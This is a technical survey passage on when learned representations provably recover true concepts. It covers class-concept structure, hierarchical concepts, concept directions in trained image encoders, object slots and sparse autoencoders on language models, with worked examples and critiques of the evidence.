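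A binary matrix M, which the learner does not see, links classes to concepts. It has a row for each class-dependent concept and a column for each class. An entry is 1 if the class influences the concept's distribution, in which case we say that the class has the concept. Sharks have the first three concepts in the list above, and turtles have the last two. A 0 means only that the class label makes no difference to the concept's distribution.

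### Why a blend needs more connections

The matrix M can rule out the rotation that remained when only the means of Gaussian variables changed between environments. Suppose a learner has three batches of toys, one unlabelled, one labelled "fire brigade" and one labelled "garden". Let colour z₁ and size z₂ be independent with variance 1. Compared with the unlabelled batch, the mean of colour is 1 higher in the fire brigade batch, and the mean of size is 1 higher in the garden batch.

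| Batch | Mean of (z₁, z₂) | Mean of (w₁, w₂) after a 45-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Fire brigade | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Garden | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |

Both w₁ and w₂ depend on both labels, so the rotated description has four connections between labels and variables, while the description by colour and size has two. Every other rotation also has four, except quarter turns, which only reorder the variables or change their signs. A learner that looks for the fewest connections therefore finds colour and size.

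The general proof works the same way. If two models fit equally well, an invertible function turns the concepts of one into the concepts of the other. Differentiating with respect to the class variables gives D̂ = TD, where D contains the response of each true concept to each class, D̂ contains the response of each learned variable to each class, and T contains the response of each learned variable to each true concept. Unless effects cancel exactly, a learned variable that responds to a concept also responds to every class that has the concept. Since T is invertible, we can pair each true concept with its own learned variable that responds to it, and this variable has all of the concept's connections. Zheng and colleagues require that the learned model have no more connections in total than the true one, so the learned variable can't have any extra connections. The learner therefore recovers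 M up to the order of its rows.

The learned variable for concept i can therefore depend on another concept k only if every class that has k also has i.

The pairwise theorem applies the rule to two classes. If one class has a concept that the other lacks, the learned variable for that concept does not depend on any concept the other class has. For sharks and turtles, the learned variable for "shell" does not depend on "predator", "sleek body" or "ocean". The variables for "predator" and "sleek body" do not depend on "ocean" or "shell", but each may mix the two concepts, because sharks have both and turtles have neither. A corollary extends the theorem to any set of classes.

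The global theorem recovers every class-dependent concept, up to order and a separate invertible function for each. Its main condition, structural diversity, requires that each concept i appear in some class, and that every other concept appear in some class that lacks i. The theorem separates the class-independent concepts from the class-dependent ones only as a block. To separate the class-independent concepts from each other, Zheng and colleagues add a sparsity condition on how these concepts influence the pixels.

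The condition is more about the pattern of classes than their number, unlike the previous section's requirement of n + 2 datasets. Four classes could in principle support six concepts, one for each pair of classes.

### Three concepts and four classes

Zheng and colleagues illustrate structural diversity with a matrix of three concepts and four classes. The classes could be, for example, four brands of toy, and the concepts colour, size and shine.

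| Concept | Brand 1 | Brand 2 | Brand 3 | Brand 4 | Brands without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2, 3 |
| Size | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shine | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2, 4 |

To check a concept, we look at the brands without it and ask whether both other concepts occur there.

- Colour is missing from brands 2 and 3. Brand 2 has size, and brand 3 has both size and shine.
- Size is missing only from brand 1, which has colour and shine.
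- Shine is missing from brands 2 and 4. Both have size, and brand 4 has colour.

All three concepts pass. Counting the connections gives the same result. The matrix has seven ones, and if the learner replaces shine with a blend of shine and colour, the total rises to eight because the blend responds to brands 1, 3 and 4.

Now suppose brand 4 goes out of business. Colour still passes, because brand 3 has size and shine without colour. Size passes because of brand 1. But shine fails, because the only brand left without it is brand 2, which also lacks colour. The blend of shine and colour responds to brands 1 and 3, just as shine does. Replacing shine with the blend leaves the total at five connections, so the penalty doesn't favour shine.

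The pairwise theorem still guarantees most of the result. Comparing brand 1 with brand 3 separates colour from size and shine. Comparing brand 2 with brand 1 separates size from colour and shine, and comparing brand 3 with brand 2 separates shine from size. The theorem leaves open only whether the learned variable for shine also contains colour. This partial guarantee is a practical advantage over theorems that guarantee nothing once a condition fails for a single concept.

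In this example, the learned shine contains no colour, because the model requires both the concepts and the learned variables to be independent within each class. The learned colour is a function of true colour alone, so the learned shine must be independent of true colour. At every level of colour, the learned shine is therefore an invertible function of true shine that turns one fixed distribution into another. Only one increasing function and one decreasing function can do this, and a smooth model cannot switch between them as colour changes, so the function is the same at every level of colour.

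If the other assumptions of the pairwise theorem hold, the argument extends, concept by concept, to any matrix whose rows all differ, so structural diversity is sufficient but not necessary. The matrix cannot distinguish two concepts that occur in exactly the same classes. If brand 3 also disappeared, for example, colour and shine would both occur only in brand 1.

### Less visible assumptions

"Nonparametric" means that the theorem assumes no formula for the distributions, but it still requires several other assumptions. The mixing function f must again be smooth and invertible, and the class-dependent concepts must be independent of each other given the class. Zheng and colleagues defend the independence assumption with the example of wings and feathers, which are related across animals but, they argue, independent once we know that the animal is a bird. This seems doubtful for graded properties.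 Larger birds tend to have both larger wings and longer feathers, so wing size and feather length remain correlated among birds.

The samples must vary enough to prevent cancellation. Suppose brand 1 raises colour and shine by the same amount in every toy. The difference between colour and shine then does not depend on brand 1, so a learner could use this difference as a variable and need one fewer connection. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring the proportions between each class's effects on its concepts to vary across samples. Zheng and colleagues consider this condition mild when data is unlimited.

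The proof also differentiates with respect to the class variables, which assumes that class membership can change gradually and separately for each class. This assumption fails in many image datasets, where each picture has exactly one label. In the fire brigade and garden toys example, if the unlabelled batch is removed, the mean of w₁ is 0.71 in both remaining batches, so w₁ looks class-independent and only w₂ differs between them. The wrong model then has one class-dependent variable where the true model has two, so a preference for few connections favours the wrong model.

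The global theorem excludes this case by requiring that any event involving the class-dependent concepts have different probabilities under at least two settings of the class variables. The event "colour plus size is greater than 1" has the same probability in both batches, so the condition fails. Zheng and colleagues expect the condition to hold almost always in practice and say that two settings often suffice. Taken literally, however, the condition cannot hold for any finite number of settings, because by Lyapunov's convexity theorem some event about the class-dependent concepts always has probability one half under every setting. A weaker condition would probably be enough, because only events that a rival model could assign to its class-independent variables matter.

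### Synthetic data and pictures

In the synthetic experiments, Zheng and colleagues drew concepts from Gaussian distributions with zero mean and varying variances, and passed them through an invertible neural network to produce 10,000 samples. They fitted a model of the same kind, with a penalty on the connections between classes and concepts. For comparison, they also fitted it to data generated without the structural conditions. Over ten random trials, the MCC was higher and varied less when the conditions held. They computed the MCC after fitting a separate function to each variable, so a model that returned the cube of a concept would not score lower.

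These experiments support the claim that the structure matters, but they are a weaker test of the claim that the form of the distribution doesn't, because all the concepts were Gaussian. Zheng and colleagues also chose the strength of the penalty using the average MCC on the synthetic data. This can't be done with real pictures, because calculating the MCC requires the true concepts.

They then trained models on five image datasets: Fashion-MNIST (clothing), EMNIST (handwritten characters), AnimalFace, Flower102 and FFHQ (human faces). For most of these, they changed the learned variables with the largest standard deviations one at a time and looked at the resulting images. Three variables appeared to control sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width for pullovers, and heel height, ankle width and toe box width for ankle boots. For flowers, they tested whether one concept, "blooming",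 stayed the same across different angles and surroundings.

This is much weaker evidence than the MCC, because nobody knows the true variables behind the photographs. Observers judge a learned variable by naming the change they see, and many blends of variables also have names. If a learned variable were the sum of sleeve length and torso length, an observer might call it "size" and count it as a success. Locatello and colleagues had already found that training without any guarantee sometimes yields variables that track single factors, so a few good examples do not show that the theorem's conditions were responsible.

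Some of the named concepts also fit poorly with the theory. In EMNIST, the leading variables for the digits were angle, height and thickness, which vary among drawings of the same digit. Zheng and colleagues also use AWA2, a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, in an appendix. The leading variables there were orientation, size and the number of animals in the picture. These variables look more like class-independent variables than like properties that some classes have and others lack. The theorem separates class-independent variables from each other only under the extra condition on pixels.

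The appendix also reports disentanglement scores of 8.135 on one measure and 16.533 on another, and describes them as strong. Both measures normally run from 0 to 1, and if these values are percentages, they are low.

In the face images, changing the variable for age altered skin, eyes and face shape together. Changing the one for makeup altered lipstick, eye shadow and powder, and changing the one for gender altered hairstyle, head shape and eyes. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as group recovery, which the pairwise theorem predicts when several concepts occur in the same classes. That is plausible, but a model that had failed to separate the concepts would produce similar pictures.

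### Do natural classes differ in the right way?

Zheng and colleagues give dog breeds as a case where their method fails. If overlapping features such as "barks" and "furry" define every breed, no comparison between breeds can separate them. Adding cats helps with "barks", because cats have fur and don't bark. But "furry" still fails structural diversity until the data include a class that barks without fur, such as a hairless breed of dog. They say such cases require the stronger assumptions of earlier theories, such as linearity.

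If concepts were distributed at random, the condition would be easy to meet. Suppose there are 50 classes and ten concepts, and a fair coin toss decides whether each class has each concept. The probability that every class with one given concept also has another is (3/4)⁵⁰. There are 90 ordered pairs of concepts, so the chance that any pair violates the condition is at most about 1 in 20,000.

But real traits are often nested. Every animal with feathers has a backbone, so the backbone fails structural diversity no matter how many species we add. Nesting is common among classes that form a taxonomy. The independence argument from the toy example can still show that nested concepts are recoverable, but only if they are independent within each class. Traits that always occur together are harder to separate, because this requires a class that has one without the other, which may not exist in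 nature. When the classes are man-made, as with brands or document types, someone can sometimes collect the missing class.

The recovered matrix can also help people name the learned variables. Someone who knows which animals have shells can look for the variable that responds to exactly those classes, without inspecting individual pictures. This works if no other concept has the same classes.

### Concepts that contain other concepts

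*Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines concepts as discrete variables arranged in a hierarchy. A dog's breed, for instance, influences both its eyes and its fur. The lowest concepts, such as eye shape, combine with continuous variables, such as lighting and camera angle, to produce the picture. Higher concepts influence the picture only through lower ones. The learner receives unlabeled pictures.

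Recovery has three steps. The first finds the combined state of all the lowest concepts. For a fixed combination, gradual changes in lighting and angle produce a connected set of pictures. Since f is invertible, the sets for different combinations don't overlap, so the learner can tell which combination produced a picture. This requires the continuous variables to range over a connected set and f to be continuous in them.

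The second step splits the combined state into separate concepts. For any two of the lowest concepts, each must influence at least one part of the picture that the other does not. Structural diversity, when it holds for every concept, places the same requirement on classes instead of parts of the picture. The learner then recovers each concept, but not the order of the concepts or the original labels of their values. For example, it may label round eyes "2" and narrow eyes "1".

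The third step is to find the higher concepts from the dependence among the lower ones. Suppose a 3 × 3 table gives the probability of each combination of three eye shapes and three coat types. If eyes and coat are independent, the table is a product of a column and a row, so its rank is 1. If two breeds account for all the dependence, the table is a sum of two such products, one for each breed, and its rank is normally 2. The rank thus gives the number of values the hidden concept "breed" must have to explain the dependence. Kong, Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this, using a form of rank that allows only non-negative products, and combine the results for many groups of concepts into a graph.

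This step requires that each higher concept have enough lower concepts and neighbours to reveal it, that no three concepts all be linked to one another if one of them is a higher concept, and that every combination of values have positive probability. A strict taxonomy, in which one breed never has another breed's coat, violates the last condition. Even when all the conditions hold, the data cannot determine the direction of some links or reveal certain redundant layers.

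On nine simulated hierarchies, the method recovered the graph with F1 scores (a measure that combines missed and spurious links) between 0.93 and 0.98, while an earlier method without higher-level concepts scored between 0.63 and 0.69. For real pictures, Kong, Chen and colleagues examined a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise in steps. Adding "dog" to the prompt worked only at the first step, while adding "wide eyes" still worked at step 5, which suggests that the model determines high-level concepts earlier. They state that their theorems do not guarantee that diffusion models recover the hierarchy.

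Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) later change what the levels contain in *Beyond the Black Box*, using continuous visual concepts and paired texts and pictures. They treat a high-level concept as a selection of compatible parts. For example, wheels, a frame and handlebars count as a bicycle only when they fit together. The parts therefore remain dependent on one another once we know the object is a bicycle, whereas Zheng and colleagues assume independence within a class. The proof starts from the text and works down, using each recovered level to identify the next.

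Their sparsity condition requires that, for each part, some set of higher-level concepts share that part and nothing else. If bicycles and cars share only wheels, comparing them isolates the wheel. When every part meets this condition, no part's set of higher-level concepts is contained in another part's set, which is again the requirement behind structural diversity. The theorem also requires the higher-level concepts to affect their parts in sufficiently different ways. If knights and horses always appear together, the learner obtains a single concept that combines them, and it can separate the two only if it sees pictures of one without the other.

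To test the idea, they trained sparse autoencoders on a diffusion model at three noise levels. The strongest feature affected 53% of the pixels on average at the noisiest level and 27% at the least noisy. This supports a coarse-to-fine order, but it does not show that any single feature matches a true concept.

Kong, Xie and colleagues (*Learning by Analogy*, 2025) apply a related hierarchy to new combinations of concepts. A model that has seen chickens eating rice, and peacocks without rice, could generate a peacock eating rice if both birds share the lower-level concept "beak". This works if the inputs to every part of the hierarchy stay within the range that the training examples cover. They also prove that pairs of text and pictures can determine the individual concepts, under conditions that include invertibility and conditional independence.

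For text, *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) proves that discrete concepts can be recovered at every level of a selection hierarchy, up to a relabelling of each concept's values. The proof first uses ranks and conditional independence to find which observed variables belong to the same hidden concept. It then merges configurations of those variables that lead to the same predictions, treats each merged group as one value of the concept, and repeats this one level up. Two meanings that have the same consequences for everything else in the text therefore become a single value, even if a person has a separate word for each.

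## Concepts as directions in a trained image network

Rajendran and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues train a new model to recover concepts, but people often want to explain a network that already exists. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) ask when a method that searches a trained network for concepts, without labels, is guaranteed to find the true ones. They give the example of an image classifier that mistakes a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. Most of the jack-o'-lantern pictures it learned from have dark backgrounds, so a good explanation would attribute the mistake to darkness. A method that finds only a blend of darkness and some other concept would suggest the wrong cause. Two of their theorems hold even if the concepts are strongly correlated.

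### A fixed embedding

A mixing function f turns K true components z = (z₁, …, z_K) into a picture x = f(z). A trained encoder h turns the picture into a representation e = h(x), called an embedding, with K entries. The encoder may come from a classifier, an autoencoder or any other kind of training. The main assumption is that the embedding encodes the components linearly, so e = Dz for some unknown invertible matrix D.

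A concept is then a direction m in the embedding space, and its value in a picture is the inner product ⟨m, e⟩. The method must choose K directions, the rows of a matrix M, so that Me equals z up to order and scale.

Linearity makes the problem much easier, because the encoder has already undone the nonlinear part of f and only D is unknown. But the embedding is fixed, so linearity is a factual claim about the network and may be false. If it holds only for some region of similar pictures, the theorems apply within that region.

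### What correlation does to the standard methods

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds orthogonal directions whose values are uncorrelated. It recovers the true components, up to order and sign, if they are uncorrelated, have different variances and lie along orthogonal directions in the embedding. ICA allows any invertible D, but the components must be independent and at most one can be Gaussian.

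Real concepts often violate these conditions. Suppose pictures of rooms vary in floor colour z₁ and wall colour z₂. Each has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because people like matching colours. Suppose also that the embedding e already equals (z₁, z₂). PCA computes the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with variances 1.8 and 0.2. It therefore replaces the colours with their sum and difference, and the MCC drops from 1 to 0.63. A correlation of 0.01 would give the same directions, because the colours have equal variances.

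ICA fails for a related reason. It optimises for independent outputs, which are uncorrelated, so they can't be two colours that correlate at 0.8. An uncorrelated pair can reach an MCC of at most (√1.8 + √0.2)/2, or about 0.89, with these colours, and ICA's objective doesn't favour the pair that reaches it.

### Components that change different pixels

Leemann and colleagues replace assumptions about the distribution of z with assumptions about f. The Jacobian J_f(z) has a row for each pixel and a column for each component, and each entry is the rate at which the pixel changes with the component. The mixing function f has disjoint mechanisms if, for every z, each row has at most one non-zero entry. Equivalently, |J_f|ᵀ|J_f| is diagonal, where the bars mean the absolute value of each entry. A component may affect different pixels in different pictures, as an object's position does.

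Nobody observes f, but anyone with the network can compute the encoder's Jacobian, J_h, by backpropagation. Leemann and colleagues relate J_h to J_f, the Jacobian of f, by requiring a faithful encoder, which means that e = Dz and that the embedding does not respond to pixel changes that no component could produce. J_h is then D times the pseudo-inverse of J_f. When the columns of J_f are disjoint, the rows of the pseudo-inverse are the same columns rescaled, so each row involves only one component's pixels. Faithfulness is a demanding requirement, since adversarial examples show that many networks respond to pixel patterns with no visible meaning.

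Suppose each picture of a room has one floor pixel, x₁ = z₁, and one wall pixel, x₂ = z₂, and the encoder computes e₁ = z₁ + z₂ and e₂ = z₁ − z₂. The gradient of e₁ with respect to the pixels is (1, 1), and that of e₂ is (1, −1), so both entries respond to both pixels. The gradient of e₁ + e₂ is (2, 0), and that of e₁ − e₂ is (0, 2). Up to order and scale, no other pair of linear combinations of e₁ and e₂ has disjoint gradients. The correlation of 0.8 does not affect this result, because the gradients do not depend on how often each pair of colours occurs.

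The theorem generalises this example. If f has disjoint mechanisms, h is faithful, and the rows of MJ_h are non-zero and disjoint for at least one picture, then Me equals z up to order and scale. If one learned direction contained two true components, some other learned direction would have to contain at least one of the same two, because M is invertible. Both directions would then respond to that component's pixels, so their gradients would overlap, contradicting the assumption that the rows are disjoint.

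With exact gradients, the method could pick K pixels from a single picture and invert a K × K matrix. Real gradients are noisy, so Leemann and colleagues instead minimise an average over many pictures:

L(M) = E‖RRᵀ − I‖²

R is the matrix MJ_h(x) after taking absolute values and scaling each row to length 1. The norm is the sum of the squares of all entries. Each off-diagonal entry of RRᵀ measures how much the gradients of two directions overlap. In the room example, the loss is 2 for the original entries e₁ and e₂, and 0 for the true directions.

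### Components with orthogonal effects

Many components affect the same pixels. For example, moving a bright bar to the right brightens the pixels at its right edge and darkens those at its left, while making the bar brighter brightens both edges. When we multiply these two effects pixel by pixel and add up the products, the products from the two edges cancel, so the effects are orthogonal even though they overlap.

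A mixing function has independent mechanisms if the columns of J_f are orthogonal for every z, so that J_fᵀJ_f is diagonal. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* introduced this condition, which does not require the components to be statistically independent. The objective is the same as before, except that R keeps the signs of the gradients.

The gradients have to be checked at more than one picture, because blended entries can have orthogonal gradients at a single picture. In the room example, the blended entries e₁ and e₂ have gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal, so they pass the test. If the same change in floor colour moves the floor pixel twice as far in a second picture, the gradients there become (½, 1) and (½, −1). Their inner product is ¼ − 1 = −¾, so the blend fails. The true directions still have gradients along (1, 0) and (0, 1), so they pass at both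 pictures.

The theorem therefore requires two pictures between which no two components' gradients change in length by the same factor. If f has independent mechanisms, h is faithful and MJ_h has orthogonal rows at both pictures, then Me again equals z up to order and scale. Apart from scale, orthogonality at one picture leaves only a rotation undetermined, and the different factors rule out every rotation that does more than reorder the components or change their signs. PCA uses the same algebra but applies it to variances, which depend on the pictures in the dataset.

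Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, later proved that the remaining ambiguity consists of the changes of variables compatible with both the assumptions about the distribution and the assumptions about the mixing. This general theorem clarifies the difference from ICA, which relies heavily on assumptions about the distribution. Leemann and colleagues assume nothing about the distribution, so their assumptions about f and h have to rule out every unwanted change.

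### Bars, shapes and birds

Leemann and colleagues first tested the theorems on two artificial datasets, using exact encoders whose outputs they mixed with a random matrix. In FourBars, three bars change colour and a fourth moves up and down. The components affect different pixels, but all the gradients have equal magnitude. In ColorBar, a single bar changes colour, width and vertical position, so the effects overlap but remain orthogonal. As the theorems predict, only the disjointness criterion worked on FourBars and only the orthogonality criterion worked on ColorBar.

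They then trained real encoders on Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes whose six components are the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size, shape and orientation. They chose the training scenes so that two components were correlated, and scored the encoders on scenes where the components were uncorrelated. Their main score, DCI, is 1 if each learned variable helps predict only one true component, and 0 if each helps predict all of them equally.

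The disjointness criterion scored highest in 11 of the 12 combinations of four variational autoencoder types and three correlated pairs. For the BetaVAE with correlated floor and wall colours, the embedding's own axes scored 0.50, PCA 0.26, ICA 0.57, the orthogonality criterion 0.62 and the disjointness criterion 0.64. The disjointness criterion's relative gain over the original axes was largest here, at 29%, and most of its other gains were below 15%. These scores are averages over six components, and the gain was larger for the two correlated components alone, where the score rose from 0.58 to 0.87. In the one exception, a FactorVAE with correlated orientation and size, both criteria lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.60 or less.

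The components were given a Gaussian distribution so that the strength of the correlation could be varied. The BetaVAE and ICA began to perform worse once the correlation between floor and wall colour exceeded 0.5. Up to a correlation of 0.85, the two new criteria scored about 0.145 higher than the BetaVAE on average. Beyond that, the advantage disappeared, possibly because the encoder no longer represented the two colours separately, in which case no choice of directions could recover them.

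The results were less favourable for a classifier trained on eight classes of these scenes. In the table, s is the typical difference between the two correlated colours on a scale from 0 to 1, so a smaller s means a stronger correlation.

| Directions | Uncorrelated | s = 0.2 | s = 0.15 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding's own axes | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| PCA | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
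| ICA | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Orthogonality criterion | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Disjointness criterion | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The disjointness criterion scores highest in every correlated setting, mainly because ICA scores lower there. The criterion's score never exceeds 0.44, so it is far from recovering the components, and without correlation ICA is much better. On MPI3D-real, a set of photographs of a robot arm, one of the two new criteria has the highest score in only seven of 12 combinations, often by less than the standard error. Leemann and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoders, whose blurry reconstructions suggest that the embeddings lack information about the arm.

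The disjointness criterion usually performed better than the orthogonality criterion, although orthogonality is the weaker assumption. When Leemann and colleagues added noise to the gradients of an artificial dataset that met the conditions of both theorems, the disjointness criterion was slightly more accurate at every noise level. The gap may therefore come more from optimisation than from the images.

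Finally, they searched for 30 directions in the 512-dimensional embedding of a network trained to recognise 200 species of birds. The true components of these photographs are unknown, so they matched each direction to the one of 312 annotated attributes it correlated with most strongly. One direction separated white birds from black ones. The average rank correlation was 0.56 for the disjointness criterion, 0.55 for ConceptSHAP (an earlier method without guarantees) and 0.44 for PCA. Since PCA did little better than random directions, much of each score comes from choosing the best match among 312 attributes. The advantage over ConceptSHAP is small, and the proof gives little reason to expect any, because the components of bird photographs surely share pixels.

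*FACE* (2025), a more recent label-free method, factorises a network's activations into concepts and requires the result to agree with the network's predictions. For one picture of a rabbit, it ranks body fur as the most important concept, whereas an earlier method ranked the head first. The constraint concerns what the network uses to make its decision, which may differ from the components that generated the picture.

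### Lighting

Lighting violates both of Leemann and colleagues' conditions. Suppose a brightness L multiplies every pixel, so that a floor pixel with reflectance a has the value La. Lighting then affects every pixel that any other component affects. Its effect is also not orthogonal to the effect of making the floor paler, because both raise the values of the floor pixels. If all pixels are equally bright and the floor covers a share p of them, the cosine of the angle between the two effects is √p, which is 0.71 for a floor that fills half the picture and 0.1 for an object that fills 1% of it. A change of hue can be orthogonal to lighting only if it leaves the sum of the squared pixel values unchanged.

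In such cases the search can reject the right answer. Suppose a picture has one floor pixel and one white wall pixel, and the lighting L and the floor's reflectance a both equal 1. A correct encoder reads the lighting from the wall pixel and divides the floor pixel by the wall pixel to get the reflectance. The gradients of these two outputs with respect to the floor and wall pixels are (0, 1) and (1, −1), which are not orthogonal.

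Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that most real images do not strictly satisfy their conditions, and expect the results to depend on the size of the violation. Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2023), in *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis*, give a reason to expect small violations. They prove that if the components affect the observations in independent, random directions, their effects are approximately orthogonal with high probability, which increases with the number of observed variables. This result does not cover components whose effects share a pattern, such as brighter light and paler surfaces, so adding pixels does not make those effects orthogonal.

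### Objects as groups of variables

Colour and shape overlap at an object's outline, but two separate objects mostly occupy different pixels. In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) therefore apply a disjointness condition to whole objects. Here a concept is a slot, a group of latent variables that together describe one object. Each pixel may depend on at most one slot, but that slot can differ between pictures.

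They also need a condition that prevents one slot from holding two objects. For any way of dividing an object's pixels into two parts, the ranks of the two parts' Jacobians must add up to more than the rank of the whole. Suppose a slot holds a ball's colour and horizontal position. If the left and right halves of the ball each depend on both numbers, each half has rank 2, and so does the whole ball, because the halves share those numbers. If a slot held two unrelated balls, their ranks would add up to exactly the rank of the whole, which would violate the condition.

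Under these conditions, a model recovers each object's slot if it is invertible, has the right number of latent variables, and has slots that also affect separate pixels. Recovery is up to the order of the slots and an arbitrary invertible function within each slot. The slots may depend on one another, as long as every combination of values is possible. The proof works by counting latent variables. A learned slot that covers parts of two objects has to store shared information about both, so the model either runs out of variables or lets two slots affect the same pixel. An advantage over Leemann and colleagues' theorem is that the encoding need not be linear, but a ball's colour and position may remain mixed.

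Of 180 models trained on synthetic data, those with both low reconstruction error and little overlap between slots recovered the objects. Three existing types of object-based network showed a similar trend on images of simple shapes. These networks had more latent variables than the theorem allows, and their slots also stored information about other objects. The theorem does not cover reflections, transparent objects or the borders where one object hides another. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* lists excluding occlusion as one of the restrictions that limit such theories.

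*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) relaxes the condition so that objects can share pixels. It requires that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts, with complexity measured by derivatives of f. At order 0, different concepts never affect the same pixel. At order 1, they may, but their effects must add, so every second derivative that involves both concepts is zero. At order 2, one concept may change the effect of another, but third derivatives that involve both must be zero. Within a concept, the corresponding derivatives must not vanish in a way that would let the concept split into two. The proofs cover orders 0 to 2 and again recover each group up to the ordering of the groups and an invertible function.

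This allows some reflections, and a haze that adds to every pixel, but not a single brightness that multiplies the whole picture. Order 1 fails because the product of brightness and reflectance has a non-zero mixed second derivative. Order 2 fails because the condition on different concepts requires pixel values to be linear in the brightness variable, which makes their third derivative in that variable zero, while the condition within a concept requires that derivative to be non-zero.

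The later object-based theorems also cover new combinations of familiar concepts, such as a chair on a beach when the training pictures showed chairs only indoors. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) proves that an autoencoder can handle such combinations if its decoder has a suitable structure and its encoder stays consistent with the decoder on them. Conditions like those of Leemann and colleagues separate concepts in the pictures the data cover, but do not guarantee that the separation extends to new combinations. In tests on two sets of artificial scenes, a network with a penalty on interactions between slots separated objects about as well as networks designed for that purpose. Evidence from natural photographs is harder to obtain, and *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports a chronic lack of scalable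 benchmarks.

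## Concepts as sparse features of a trained network

Leemann and colleagues assume that a network's embedding has as many entries as there are concepts. A language model probably encodes many more concepts than its embedding has entries. Pythia-160M, a small model, represents each token (a word or part of a word) by 768 numbers at each layer, whereas the text it processes involves many thousands of topics, names and grammatical roles. No linear map could recover all of these from 768 numbers if they varied freely, but if only a few occur at any one token, the representation may still determine which ones. Sparse autoencoders rely on this sparsity to learn a dictionary of vectors, and a concept is then defined as one vector in that dictionary.

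*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that mentions a muddy footprint and a broken window. To predict the word "burglary", the model combines a multiple of the vector for the footprint with a multiple of the vector for the window. A good dictionary would contain both vectors, and the autoencoder would use both for this sentence.

### Encoder, decoder and the TopK rule

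Let x now be the network's representation of an input, with N entries, and let the dictionary have K vectors, where K is larger than N. The encoder turns x into a code z with K entries:

z = TopK(W(x − b))

Here W is a learned matrix and b a learned vector. The TopK rule keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the representation:

x̂ = Dz + b

The columns of D are the dictionary vectors, usually scaled to length 1. A dictionary vector is active in an input if its entry in the code is not zero. Training adjusts W, D and b to minimize the average squared error ‖x − x̂‖². The older, standard version has no fixed k. It sets negative entries to zero and adds an L1 penalty on the sum of the remaining ones, which pushes most entries to zero.

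### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

If the network has true concept vectors, we can ask whether another training run would produce the same learned dictionary, and whether that dictionary contains the true vectors. We can test the first by training the dictionary twice with different random seeds, but we can't test the second directly on a language model because the true vectors are unknown.

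If every run recovered exactly the true vectors, up to order and scale, all the runs would match, so agreement between runs is necessary for full recovery. It is not sufficient, because the runs may share a mistake. Suppose thunder and lightning occur together in every training text, always in the same proportion. A single vector for "thunderstorm" then reconstructs the data as well as two separate vectors, and it leaves room in the code for something else. Every run could therefore learn the same dictionary, with a vector for "thunderstorm" but none for thunder or lightning alone. The earlier methods also could not separate concepts that always occur together, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes the same limit for reconstruction objectives.

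Agreement between runs is not always necessary, because surplus vectors can differ from run to run even when no concept is missing. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, measured agreement using a version of the MCC that replaces correlations with the cosines of the angles between paired vectors. They generated artificial data from 80 true vectors and trained dictionaries of 160. The score was 0.95 between learned and true vectors, but only 0.77 between two runs. The first score counts only the 80 learned vectors paired with the true ones, so the other 80 can change between runs without affecting it.

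The same researchers also warn that the runs may agree well on an incomplete dictionary if k is smaller than the true number of active features.

### One point with two codes

Even a dictionary that never changes may leave the active concepts undetermined. Take a representation with two entries and three dictionary vectors: red (1, 0), shiny (0, 1) and fire engine (1, 1)/√2. With k = 2, the point (2, 1) has two codes:

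(2, 1) = 2 · red + 1 · shiny

(2, 1) = 1 · red + √2 · fire engine

Both codes use two vectors and have no reconstruction error. One encoder could therefore output the code for a shiny red thing and another the code for a red fire engine, and we could not tell from the error which is right. An L1 penalty would favor the fire engine code, because its entries sum to 2.41 and the other code's to 3, but this is not evidence that the network represents a fire engine. If negative entries are allowed, 2√2 · fire engine − 1 · shiny is a third solution.

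The dictionary fails here because its vectors are too dependent on one another. The usual safeguard is the restricted isometry property, which requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some δ below 1 and every sufficiently sparse z. In words, decoding must roughly preserve the length of a code. To make codes with k active vectors unique, the inequality must hold for up to 2k vectors at a time, because the difference between two such codes can involve 2k vectors.

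In the order red, shiny, fire engine, the two codes are (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, √2). Their difference is (1, 1, −√2), which has squared length 4. The decoder maps this difference to (1, 1) − (1, 1) = (0, 0), so the inequality becomes 4(1 − δ) ≤ 0, which requires δ to be at least 1. The three vectors together therefore violate the property, although each pair satisfies it with δ no larger than 0.71. Any three vectors in a plane violate it in the same way. A 768-dimensional space can contain 80 linearly independent vectors, so a real dictionary with k = 40 could satisfy the property.

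*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) extends the example to an impossibility theorem. For every k ≥ 2, the paper constructs a dictionary such that, for every continuous encoder, another encoder produces exactly the same reconstructions but activates different vectors on some inputs. The dictionary contains k perpendicular vectors and two tilted vectors in the plane of the last two perpendicular ones, so an encoder can replace one pair with the other.

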